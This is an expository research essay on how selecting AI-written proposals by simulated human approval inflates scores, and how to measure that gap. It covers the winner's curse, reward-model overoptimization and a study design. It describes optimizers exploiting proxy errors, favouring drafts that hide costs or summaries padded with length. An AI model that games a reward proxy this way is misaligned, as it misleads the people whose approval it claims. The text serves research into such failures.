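# Measuring the gap between simulated and real endorsement after optimization

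## What is compared: simulated endorsement, real endorsement and the effect of selection

Some AI systems write proposals on behalf of groups of people: a joint statement on a disputed question, a fact-checking note, a draft policy, a rule for an assistant to follow. Asking everyone about every draft would take too long, so such a system uses a model to predict how people would judge each draft and returns the one with the highest predicted approval. The predicted approval is the proposal's *simulated endorsement*. Its *real endorsement* is the approval it gets when actual people are asked the same question. The two can differ because the model's predictions are inaccurate in general, and because picking the highest prediction tends to pick a proposal whose approval the model happens to overestimate. Anyone relying on the prediction needs to know how large the difference is for the chosen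 proposals and how much of it is due to selection.

### From opinions to a winning proposal

The process starts with information about each person, such as a paragraph of opinion, an interview transcript, a history of past ratings or just a demographic profile. A generator, nearly always a large language model, then writes several candidate proposals. A simulator uses each person's information to predict how that person would judge each candidate. The simulator can be any model that makes such predictions, including a language model with suitable instructions or a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score texts. An aggregation rule combines the individual predictions into one score or ranking, and the system returns the top candidate.

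*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system of this kind from Google DeepMind, as a simulated election. The simulator predicts how each member would rank, for example, 32 candidate statements, and a ranked-choice voting rule finds the winner. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline with the same structure for Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts. A generator writes 100 candidate notes for a post from the notes users have already proposed. A neural network trained on past ratings predicts how each member of a random sample of raters would judge each candidate. The platform's own algorithm aggregates those predictions, giving more weight to approval from raters who usually disagree with one another. The system then discards candidates that fail checks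 on neutrality, speculation, links or length, and keeps the highest scorer among the rest.

*Best-of-N selection* generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest simulated endorsement. N is the simplest measure of *selection pressure*, or how hard the system has optimized the simulated score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the selected outputs have moved from what the generator would ordinarily write. For best-of-N, this divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, which is about 2.5 for 32 candidates, 3.6 for 100, and only 10 for the 60,000 in the paper's largest run. Divergence is not a reliable way to compare selection pressure across different kinds of optimizer. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights step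 by step toward higher scores, needed far more divergence than best-of-N to get a comparable effect.

A system can apply selection pressure without sampling a batch of candidates. In *Agora* (2026), the optimizer is a human user, who rewrites a policy while GPT-4.1 predicts each interviewee's support for it on a scale from 0 to 100. A leaderboard encourages users to raise the total, and a user who tries twenty wordings and keeps the best-scoring one has done something close to best-of-20. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the pressure during training. The model writes ten responses to a user's account of a personal conflict, a frozen copy of the model predicts which of the affected parties would veto each response, and training moves the model toward the responses with no predicted vetoes. The trained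 model then answers without a selection step, but simulated approval has still shaped its responses.

The opinions fed into a simulation may also misrepresent the users. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) run a public platform on which AI agents write and rank statements for absent users. Opinions that the agents wrote from stored memory were more similar to each other (a mean cosine similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical direction in the embedding space) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649, though from only 33 opinions). The authors suspect that the agents expressed the model's own leanings instead of what they knew about their users. If so, some of the simulated votes reflect the preferences of one language model rather than those of separate users.

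### Why the comparison matters for alignment

Some proposals in AI alignment base an AI system's values or rules on what the people affected would accept. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Ideally, a system would act on the agreement that all affected parties would reach in a fair negotiation, but real negotiation is slow and resource-intensive, so they propose substitutes that require fewer resources. One is virtual bargaining, in which the system simulates each party's interests and works out what the parties would agree to. The moral weight of the outcome comes from the parties' acceptance. If an optimizer searches for the wording that does best with simulated parties, and those parties are easier to please than the real ones, it may select wording that the real parties would reject. The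 simulated acceptance would then fail to justify the outcome. Levine and colleagues' experiment did not test for this problem, because they compared virtual bargaining's answers, which were almost all correct, with answers they had labelled themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not ask any of the stakeholders whose vetoes they simulated, and they warn that the simulation may carry the model's stereotypes and cultural biases.

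### Three gaps

Let $S(x)$ be the simulated endorsement of a proposal $x$, averaged over a population, and let $R(x)$ be the real endorsement of $x$ in the same population. Let $S_0$ and $R_0$ be their averages over candidates drawn at random from the generator, and let $S_N$ and $R_N$ be their averages over winning proposals, each chosen from $N$ candidates. Three differences follow.

- The *pre-selection gap* is $S_0 - R_0$: how far the simulator overstates approval of ordinary, unselected candidates.
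- The *post-selection gap* is $S_N - R_N$: how far it overstates approval of the winners.
- The *overoptimization gap* is the post-selection gap minus the pre-selection gap. Rearranging the terms gives $(S_N - S_0) - (R_N - R_0)$, the simulated gain from selection minus the real gain.

Take some invented figures. Random candidates average 54% simulated endorsement and 51% real endorsement, and selected candidates average 68% and 59%.

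| | Simulated | Real | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 54 | 51 | 3 |
| Selected candidates | 68 | 59 | 9 |
| Gain from selection | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The pre-selection gap is 3 points and the post-selection gap is 9, so the overoptimization gap is 6 points. The bottom row shows the same 6 points as the simulated gain of 14 minus the real gain of 8. Selection did help, since real people liked the winners 8 points better than they liked random candidates, but the improvement was only a little over half of what the simulator predicted.

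A study that measures only the winners would find the 9-point gap but could not show how much of it came from selection. It could also find no gap when selection had inflated the scores. If the simulator understated endorsement of ordinary candidates by 6 points and selection then added 6 points of inflation, the winners' simulated and real scores would match exactly, but changing N would break the match. A simulator that overstates endorsement of every proposal by 10 points has a large post-selection gap but an overoptimization gap of zero. It picks the same winner as an unbiased simulator would, and a user can correct its scores by subtracting 10.

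The overoptimization gap measures the inflation attributed to selection but does not identify its mechanism. Some of the inflation is usually the winner's curse, in which the highest-scoring option tends to score high partly because of error. Some may come from a plausible fault in the simulator, which could rank proposals correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) replaced 176 real Republican participants with simulated ones matched one to one, and found that the language model overestimated how well its own headline rewrites would work. It did so even though the study compared a rewrite with an original and did not search over many candidates.

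Gao and colleagues measure the same quantity in different units. They shift each reward model's scores so that unoptimized outputs average zero. This makes the gap before selection zero, so the gap after selection is the difference between the simulated and real gains. However, their real scores come from a large "gold" reward model that stands in for people, and smaller "proxy" models trained on its labels serve as the simulator.

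### Inflated scores and reversals

Selection can inflate the simulated score and still improve the proposals, as the example shows. A worse failure is a *reversal*, in which real endorsement falls as selection pressure rises. Suppose the system in the example moves to a much larger N, and the winners now average 74% simulated and 55% real endorsement. The overoptimization gap has grown from 6 points to 16. More importantly, real endorsement has dropped from 59% to 55%, so the extra searching made the proposals worse. They are still better than random candidates, which average 51%, so a study that compared only random candidates with the final winners would find a modest improvement and miss the reversal.

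Someone who finds an inflated score should discount it but may keep selecting, while someone who finds a reversal should select less. They cannot distinguish the two cases from the simulated score alone, because under best-of-N the average top score never falls as N grows. The same is nearly true of training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimizing a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives, whatever happens to true preference.

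In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted it with $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is lost by $d = \alpha/\beta$. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses a simpler best-of-K curve, which plots the true score of the selected answer against the number of candidates K. On a programming benchmark, where the true score does not depend on anyone's opinion, the score peaked and then fell for many of the reward models it examined.

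"Overoptimization" has two meanings in this literature. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues also use the word for that decline, but they measure the amount of overoptimization by the distance between proxy and gold scores. The overoptimization gap follows this second usage, so it can be large even where the true reward has not fallen.

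### Why accuracy on ordinary survey questions does not settle the matter

Developers usually check a simulator by withholding some survey answers and having it predict them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a prominent case in which researchers built agents for 1,052 Americans and scored their answers to held-out items from the General Social Survey against each person's own consistency on a retest. This is a sensible test of whether the agents resemble the people they simulate, but it uses questions that survey professionals wrote, not questions chosen because the agents would approve of them.

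Answers to new questions are harder to predict. The same review mentions a language model, fine-tuned by Kim and Lee on the same survey, that predicted missing answers well but answers to never-asked questions less well. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 22 candidate questions for a new survey wave, in which the simulated answers differed detectably from the observed ones on at least 20 questions. On one knowledge question, an off-the-shelf model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the subject, but the observed figure was 56%. These results still describe something like the gap before selection, because no optimizer had picked the questions.

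Optimization favors candidates that the simulator overrates, even when they are too rare to raise its average error much. Suppose a simulator is right about 99 candidates in every 100 and overrates the remaining one by 30 points. Its average error is 0.3 points, which would hardly show up in an ordinary validation study. But a random set of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one that is overrated. If 30 points are enough to put that candidate first, the winners' scores are too high by 19 points on average. Overrated candidates also tend to be unlike anything in the simulator's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned to score longer answers higher because they were better in its training data, and that still does so at lengths where the extra words no longer help.

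The *Supernotes* pipeline shows how the mismatch arises in practice. De and colleagues report that their simulator predicted held-out ratings with an AUC of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and that the note the simulated jury ranked highest was the actual top-rated note 70% of the time. Both are good results, but they come from notes written by users of X. The pipeline applies the simulator to a hundred notes from a language model at a time and keeps the one with the highest score.

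A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts what happens after optimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by corrupting different shares of their training labels, used each in turn as the true judge for the others, and optimized a language model against every one. Accuracy correlated with the true outcome at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning (Spearman rank correlations), but reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different outcomes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also finds that benchmark accuracy is a strong guide for best-of-N, and treats it as necessary but insufficient for reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting poor simulators, but it doesn't establish the size of the overoptimization gap for those that score well.

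Errors in a simulator's absolute scores don't affect selection if it ranks all outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with this property is always optimal for best-of-N. Such a simulator could still inflate the winner's score by exaggerating differences, but it could never cause a reversal. This condition is demanding because "all outputs" includes the strange ones that turn up only under heavy selection. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a similar approach in behavioural experiments, where some researchers use simulations only to rank interventions because simulations tend to overstate real effects. It cautions that the rankings carry coarser information than they appear to, and that finding out how much coarser in a given domain takes trial and error against human data.

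## Why choosing the highest simulated score inflates it

Even a simulator that is right on average overrates some proposals and underrates others, and choosing the highest score favors the overrated ones. This effect is called the winner's curse. Its size is easy to work out when the errors are random. It is harder to bound when the errors follow a pattern, because an optimizer can find proposals that exploit the pattern. Patterned errors can also make the chosen proposals worse than ones picked at random.

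### Random error

Suppose a generator writes $N$ candidates on the same question. Real endorsement $R$ varies from candidate to candidate with a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$ percentage points. The simulated score adds an error:

$$S = R + E$$

The error $E$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and does not depend on $R$. If $E$ and $R$ are both normally distributed, the scores have standard deviation $\sigma_S = \sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}$.

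Let $m_N$ be the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.51 for 100. On average the winner's score lies $\sigma_S m_N$ above the score of a typical candidate. Part of that lead is real and part is error, and for normal variables the expected split follows the variances, so that error makes up a share $\sigma_E^2/\sigma_S^2$ of it. The expected gap between the winner's simulated and real endorsement is therefore

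$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_S}\, m_N$$

The remainder, $(\sigma_R^2/\sigma_S)\, m_N$, is a real gain. Since this simulator has no pre-selection gap, the formula gives both the post-selection gap and the overoptimization gap. With both standard deviations at 5 points, $\sigma_S$ is 7.07 points, and the figures are as follows:

| N | Simulated gain | Real gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
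| 16 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Half of the promised gain is illusory at every N, but real endorsement keeps rising.

How much of the gain is real depends on how much the candidates differ in real endorsement. Drafts that one language model writes from the same set of opinions may be about equally popular. If their real endorsement has a standard deviation of 2 points and the error stays at 5, best-of-16 produces a simulated gain of 9.5 points, of which 1.3 are real. The real share of the gain equals the square of the correlation between simulated and real endorsement, measured across candidates on the same question. A correlation across many questions is usually higher, because some questions are more divisive than others and a simulator can predict that difference even if it can't predict which of two drafts is more popular.

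Adding simulated people does little to shrink the error. Suppose the prediction for each person is off by 30 points in a random direction. Averaging over 900 people cuts the error to 1 point if the errors are independent. But one model usually makes all 900 predictions, so a mistake in interpreting a phrase in a draft may affect every prediction. With a shared error of 5 points on each draft, the total error for 900 people is still 5.1 points, and adding more simulated people cannot bring it below 5.

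None of this requires normal distributions. If each candidate's score is right on average, the expected top score is at least as high as the real endorsement of the best candidate, because the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. The winner's real endorsement is at most that of the best candidate. So the expected gap is never negative, and it is positive whenever errors can change which candidate wins. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after the title of a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Harrison and March on "postdecision surprises" and notes that this older work deals with errors from random noise.

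The result that real endorsement keeps rising does depend on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never occur. With the earlier simulator, which overrates one candidate in every 100 by 30 points and is right about the rest, the winner's real endorsement can fall as the number of candidates grows. If the overrating is unrelated to quality and real endorsement again has a standard deviation of 5, choosing among 20 candidates raises real endorsement by 7.7 points on average, but choosing among 100 raises it by only 5.5. With 100 candidates, an overrated one is more likely than not to be present, and it wins whatever its merits. The winners are still better than random candidates on average, and from a few hundred candidates on, real endorsement rises again because several overrated candidates then compete with one another.

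### Error that an optimizer can seek out

The damage is worse when the traits that raise a simulated score also put people off. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this case for language models trained on human feedback. He writes the reward model's score for an output as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is the probability that the output is acceptable, $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the score tracks acceptability. Training raises the score but also penalizes the generator for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. At the optimum, the trained generator produces each output with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$. A small $\lambda$ means strong selection pressure.

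When $\alpha$ is 1, Gans proves that this training always shifts the generator toward more acceptable outputs. When $\alpha$ is lower, the result depends on how the spurious feature $s$ varies among equally acceptable outputs. If $s$ has the same distribution at every level of $q$, the spurious part scales good and bad outputs equally, and training still improves them. Independent error therefore cannot cause a reversal under this form of training, although it can under best-of-N. A reversal can occur here when some outputs with low acceptability have a very high value of $s$. Gans describes a simple case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

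Three kinds of draft are enough to reproduce the problem. In the invented figures below, the simulated score is half real endorsement and half reassuring tone ($\alpha = 0.5$), and all values are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Draft | Share of generator's output | Real endorsement | Reassuring tone | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague statement | 49% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Clear compromise | 50% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
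| Reassurance that hides the costs | 1% | 30 | 100 | 65 |

For 99% of what the generator writes, tone and real endorsement go together and the simulated score is exactly right. Across all the generator's output, the score correlates with real endorsement at 0.94. The simulator would pass any ordinary validation study, even though people like its highest-scoring draft the least.

| N | Simulated endorsement of winner | Real endorsement of winner | Gap |
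|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 59 | 58 | 1 |
| 16 | 61 | 56 | 5 |
| 100 | 63 | 41 | 22 |

A little selection helps considerably because it replaces vague statements with clear compromises. By N = 100, the system usually finds at least one draft that hides the costs, and the winners are 9 points less popular than drafts picked at random. The simulated scores don't reveal this decline, since they rise by only 2 points between 16 and 100 candidates while real endorsement drops by about 15.

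Real endorsement also falls when the generator is trained against the same score and the penalty is weakened. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ gives real endorsement of 58, and a penalty of 0.01 gives 38. As the penalty approaches zero, the generator writes only the misleading draft and real endorsement settles at 30. Gans therefore advises a stronger penalty when a developer has to build preferences into the generator and cannot apply them afterwards.

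The example assumes that the bad draft exists, that the generator writes it often enough for the search to find it, and that the simulator's weakness coincides with something people dislike. A developer would want to check each assumption. The mistakes that simulators of people tend to make are relevant to the last one.

### How simulators of people err

One documented error is accepting a proposal's claims as true. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) showed 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 three sunscreen concepts: an Ayurvedic product at 499 rupees, one from a dermatologist at 699 and a Korean import at 1,299. The women rated how likely they were to buy each product and explained why. Pandey and Jajoo sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and fit with a daily routine, and marked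 whether each one counted for the product, counted against it or played no part. They fitted a regression to predict purchase intent on a five-point scale. When it used the women's reasons as well as their background and the product's features, its average error fell from 0.86 to 0.63 points.

A language model then inferred the reasons from only the background and the product description. On 30 difficult cases, the regression's average error was 1.28 points with the real reasons and 2.28 with the inferred ones. The inferred reasons did worse than no reasons (1.76) or another person's reasons (1.85). The model usually went wrong by repeating the product's selling points. For example, one respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, so the natural ingredients counted against the product. A simulated reason may instead count them in its favor, because the description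 presents them that way. The model identified 63% of the reasons that were active for the respondent, but only 21% of those it marked as active were correct. This suggests that it attributed many more reasons to people than they gave.

The study is small and covers one kind of product, and Pandey and Jajoo chose the 30 cases for their difficulty. Other language models sorted the human explanations, and nobody optimized the product descriptions. Still, an optimizer could exploit this kind of error. If a simulator counts a claim in a proposal's favor whenever the proposal makes it, drafts that make more claims will score higher, and a search over a hundred drafts will find the ones that make the most. People who distrust the claims would endorse those drafts less.

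Reward models have shown similar biases toward surface features. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on edited summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The smaller model was also tested on summaries from a forum where users tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised its score in about two thirds of cases, probably because many posts elsewhere on Reddit do ask for advice. The larger model usually got this comparison right, so scale removed this exploitable error but not the bias toward longer summaries.

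Simulated people may also lean toward answers that sound respectable. This may be why an off-the-shelf model greatly underestimated how many residents knew nothing about a subject, since admitting ignorance is mildly embarrassing. The error could also come from the model drawing on its own knowledge of the subject. If every candidate proposal asks people to support the same worthy aim, a lean toward approval raises all the scores together and doesn't affect the comparison. But if only some proposals invoke that aim, the optimizer will select for worthy-sounding language.

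A third fault is that simulated people differ too little from one another. Pandey and Jajoo assert that a language model prompted once per respondent drifts toward moderate answers. They designed one of their simulations to counter this drift but did not measure it separately. On Low and colleagues' public platform, opinions that agents wrote from stored memory resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview, which gives the claim some measured support.

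A simulator that understates how much people's support varies can inflate the winner's score even if it has no lean toward approval. Suppose people approve a proposal when their support for it exceeds zero, and support varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. A proposal with average support of 0.5 wins 69% approval, but a simulator that gets the average right and halves the spread predicts 84%. For an unpopular proposal with average support of −0.5, the simulator predicts 16% when the truth is 31%. Over an even mix of the two, these errors cancel and the pre-selection gap is zero. Choosing the highest score selects the popular proposal, so the gap after selection is 15 points. The ranking is still correct, so this fault alone inflates scores but does not cause reversals. The inflation also disappears if the simulator reports average support on a scale, because its averages are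 correct.

Simulators can also be less accurate for some social groups than for others, in which case the optimizer's gains in score may come from the groups that the simulator predicts least accurately.

### Why the usual checks do not remove the bias

Researchers in operations and management have faced a version of this problem for decades. In what Bastani and colleagues call estimate-then-optimize work, an analyst fits a predictive model to past data, uses it to find a better decision rule for prices, treatments or placements, and then reports the improvement the model predicts. An analyst who uses a simulator to select a proposal and then reports the proposal's simulated endorsement is following the same procedure.

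Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field, to see how common it is to evaluate decisions with a predictive model that helped choose them. They found 875 papers by keyword, had a language model screen the titles and abstracts, and read 111 in full. Of the 55 relevant papers, 53 (96%) did this, and 35 of those used exactly the same fitted model for both steps. As justification, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability when refitted on parts of the data, and 7 its calibration. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimization. The search covered one journal and favored papers that advertise an improvement in the abstract, so the 96% applies to papers of that type and not to data analysis in general.

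Bastani and colleagues then simulated a case in which the true gain from optimizing was zero. Several countries have used algorithms to place refugees in cities where a model predicts they will find work, and published evaluations of such algorithms report employment gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation had 43 locations and refugees whose characteristics matched published American figures. A refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal component and a location component. Some people were more employable and some cities had more jobs, but no city suited one person better than another. Because every place was filled, reassigning people could change who found work but not total expected employment.

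Bastani and colleagues trained a model on 33,000 of these refugees, used it to assign another 1,000, and then used the same model to predict how much employment would rise. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in one of the real algorithms, the predicted gain was around 60%. The other two types of model predicted smaller gains, but they warn against ranking the types by this result because other versions of the simulation reversed the order. All three models passed checks of accuracy and calibration. Refitting the models on resampled data and evaluating the same assignment again reduced the bias for two types but left it unchanged for the third.

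The simulation shows that this evaluation method produces a large estimated gain whether or not there is a real one. It does not establish that the real algorithms fail. Bansak and colleagues, who designed one of the algorithms, have since responded to the critique with estimates that do not rely on the predictive model.

An accurate model can still inflate the highest score, because accuracy is an average over ordinary cases. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, an outcome rises in a straight line as a dose increases from 0 to 0.99, where it reaches 100, and then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line is typically off by about 6 points (the root mean squared error), which most people would call a good fit. But it predicts the best outcome, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0. For a proposal, the dose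 could be the number of concessions or the warmth of the language, if people welcome more of it only up to a point that few existing proposals have passed.

Sample splitting fails in the same example. It uses a model trained on one half of the data to choose and a model trained on the other half to evaluate, so that the second model does not share the first one's accidental errors. Here there are no accidental errors, so both halves produce the same line and the same false prediction of 99.5.

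Even a model flexible enough to represent the true curve can predict a false gain. Bastani and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the model has the right form but, like nearly all modern methods, includes a penalty against extreme estimates. Employment depends only on a personal trait, and almost every past refugee went to city B. The data therefore cannot separate the trait's general effect from any effect specific to city B, and the penalty splits the estimated effect evenly between the two. The fitted model then predicts that people with a high value of the trait do better in B and people with a low value do better in A, neither of which is true. Its predictions for past cases are still excellent, because hardly anybody in the data went to A. Fitting the model to new data produces the same even split and the same false gain.

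One form of calibration would prevent this inflation. If the generator's own candidates, drawn independently, averaged 70% real endorsement when they scored 70, and likewise at every other score, then winners with a score of 70 would also average 70%, and selection would create no gap. The simulator with random error does not meet this condition. When real endorsement and the simulator's error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, a candidate that scores 10 points above average has real endorsement only 5 points above average, on average. The usual validation on survey answers and human-written texts cannot show whether a simulator meets the condition for machine-written drafts.

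Having a second simulator re-score the winner removes only the part of the error that the two simulators do not share. In the normal model with N = 16, the gap was 6.2 points. If the second simulator is as accurate as the first and they share 60% of the error variance, the second will still overstate the winner's endorsement by 3.7 points. Two language models with similar training data could easily share that much, and both might repeat a proposal's selling points, so agreement between them is weak evidence that people would agree too.

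Proposals are in one respect easier to evaluate than refugee placements, because researchers can ask a sample of real people whether they endorse the winning proposal. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city. Bastani and colleagues tested an unbiased method that uses only the cases where the algorithm's choice happens to match the real placement, but it was too noisy to be conclusive with 1,000 people and 43 locations.

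### A reversal that people judged

Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this in 2020 and found a reversal. They trained a series of language models to write summaries that an early version of their reward model would score highly, varying the penalty for departing from the starting model to get summaries at many levels of selection pressure. Hired labelers then compared these summaries with ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

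The labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. With further optimization, their approval fell below the reward model's predictions and then declined. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Stiennon and colleagues describe the heavily optimized summaries as "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies", although they still conveyed the gist of the post.

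Random error of the kind in the normal model could not have produced this decline. If Gans's formula describes the training well, independent error with any other distribution could not have produced it either. However, the formula assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real training only approximates. The reward models' tendency to score longer responses higher also suggests that the error is systematic.

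The early reward model was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons, but fewer than a fifth of them involved summaries already optimized against a previous reward model, and those were only mildly optimized. A later reward model trained with more data on optimized summaries still had trouble with them. The larger version agreed with labelers on 70% of comparisons between ordinary summaries and on 62% of comparisons between summaries from the final trained model. Some of this drop reflects harder comparisons, because the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to about 60%.

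Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N, with up to 2,048 candidates. They optimized ROUGE too, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Human ratings peaked earlier and much lower for ROUGE than for the reward models. So a better simulator allows a longer search before selection begins to do harm. With moderate pressure the method worked well, and people preferred the final model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length.

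The researchers had trained the labelers to share a particular standard for summaries, and the labelers belonged to the same workforce that had labelled the reward model's training data. Members of the public deciding whether to endorse a policy or joint statement that affects them disagree with each other more, and a simulator may fail to predict their endorsement in other ways. Still, the experiment shows that real people's approval can fall while a model's prediction of it rises.

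Gao and colleagues' later curves cover many more levels of pressure and sizes of reward model, but they use the gold reward model in place of human judges. The curves therefore don't show the gold model's own errors in predicting human judgments. If the gold model also overrated long summaries, for example, an optimizer could lengthen its outputs indefinitely and the measured gap would stay at zero.

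## Designing the comparison: which proposals, which people, which question

To measure the overoptimization gap in a particular system and find its cause, researchers have to test several kinds of proposal on the same simulator and the same people. They have to start work before anyone sees a proposal, because researchers who see the answers early can adjust the system or the analysis to fit those answers.

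### Fixing the system and the plan

The first step is to freeze everything that turns opinions into a winning proposal: the generator and its instructions, the simulator and the profiles it works from, the aggregation rule, and any filters. For a model hosted by a company, this means requesting a dated version, since the company may update the default at any time. Freezing the generator matters as much as freezing the simulator, because if the random candidates came from one generator and the winners from another, the comparison would mix the difference between the generators with the effect of selection. Gao and colleagues found that larger generators wrote better outputs and gained less from optimization, although the gap between proxy and gold scores was very similar across sizes.

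The researchers also write down the analysis in advance, including the values of N, the exact question, the main comparison and the rules for excluding participants. Exclusions can remove a large part of a sample. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked simulated and real participants to edit article summaries for a target audience. They recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They then removed 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, because they assumed it always needed editing. This left 30 people. Losses were heaviest for one of the three versions of the summary-writing system, possibly because it took longer to load. They report that looser exclusion rules led to much the same conclusions.

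In an endorsement study, excluding everyone who approves of every proposal could by itself create a gap between simulated and real endorsement. Such people may be inattentive or may like the proposals, and removing them all lowers measured endorsement. It is safer to exclude people for reasons unrelated to their verdicts, such as failing an attention check before the first proposal appears.

Researchers also need a rule for choosing which proposals to test. Stiennon and colleagues report having no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send to their labelers, and they chose what seemed best at the time. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but when the aim is to measure a gap, picking interesting or presentable winners adds another round of selection.

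### The arms

The first arm, or group of proposals, consists of random candidates from the generator. The pre-selection gap is this arm's simulated endorsement minus its real endorsement, and it includes all of the simulator's errors on ordinary drafts. If the system discards drafts that fail a check on length or neutrality, the random candidates must pass the same checks. Otherwise they will differ from the winners in both filtering and selection.

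The next arms contain winners at several values of N, for example 4, 16 and 100. They differ from the random arm only in the amount of selection, so any growth in the gap comes from selection. Without the random arm, we couldn't tell whether selection caused all, some or none of a 9-point shortfall among the winners. *Supernotes*, by De and colleagues, tested selected notes against random ones, but one value of N cannot show where further searching starts to do harm. In the earlier example with three kinds of draft, real endorsement rose from 50 to 58 at N = 4 and fell to 41 at N = 100. A study with only the two extremes would have found the decline but missed the range of N where selection helped.

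The last arm is a reference that does not depend on the simulator. One option is to use human-written proposals, since comparing against them shows whether the whole system improves on what people would otherwise have had. Developers also usually validate simulators on human-written text, so if a simulator is accurate on these proposals but inaccurate on random candidates, it probably has trouble with machine-written drafts. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as the reference for both the labelers and the simulator, a reward model whose scores they shifted so that these summaries averaged zero.

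A human-written reference can be poor. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues used the highlights that news sites print beside a story as references. Labelers gave the highlights 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article, and the opening sentences still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length. The researchers read the 20 cases in which labelers had most strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights omitted a key point, and in 10 they contained information not in the article. The people who wrote the highlights probably assumed that readers had already seen the headline. A town's existing policy text may also be a weak reference if it was written for lawyers.

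The other option is to have people select from the same N candidates. This measures how much selection by human judgment can raise real endorsement. If human selection raises it by 12 points over random candidates and simulated selection raises it by 8, the simulator achieves two thirds of the gain from human selection. The people who select must be different from the people who evaluate, because the winner's curse inflates human scores too.

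Participants should not choose which proposals to judge. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) that factors that lead people to read a text can also affect how they respond to it, so a text may look popular because of who read it. Randomly assigning texts to readers removes this problem. All the arms should also run at the same time, since standards can shift during a long study. Stiennon and colleagues checked for such drift by including the same comparison, between a baseline model's summaries and the human-written references, in most batches, and the result stayed roughly constant.

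### Using one pool for several values of N

A separate set of candidates for each N would be wasteful. Instead, the researchers can generate one pool of $M$ candidates for each question, rank them by simulated score, and work out how often each would win if the system had seen only $N$ of them. The candidate in place $r$ wins a random subset of size $N$ with probability

$$p_r = \binom{M-r}{N-1} \bigg/ \binom{M}{N}$$

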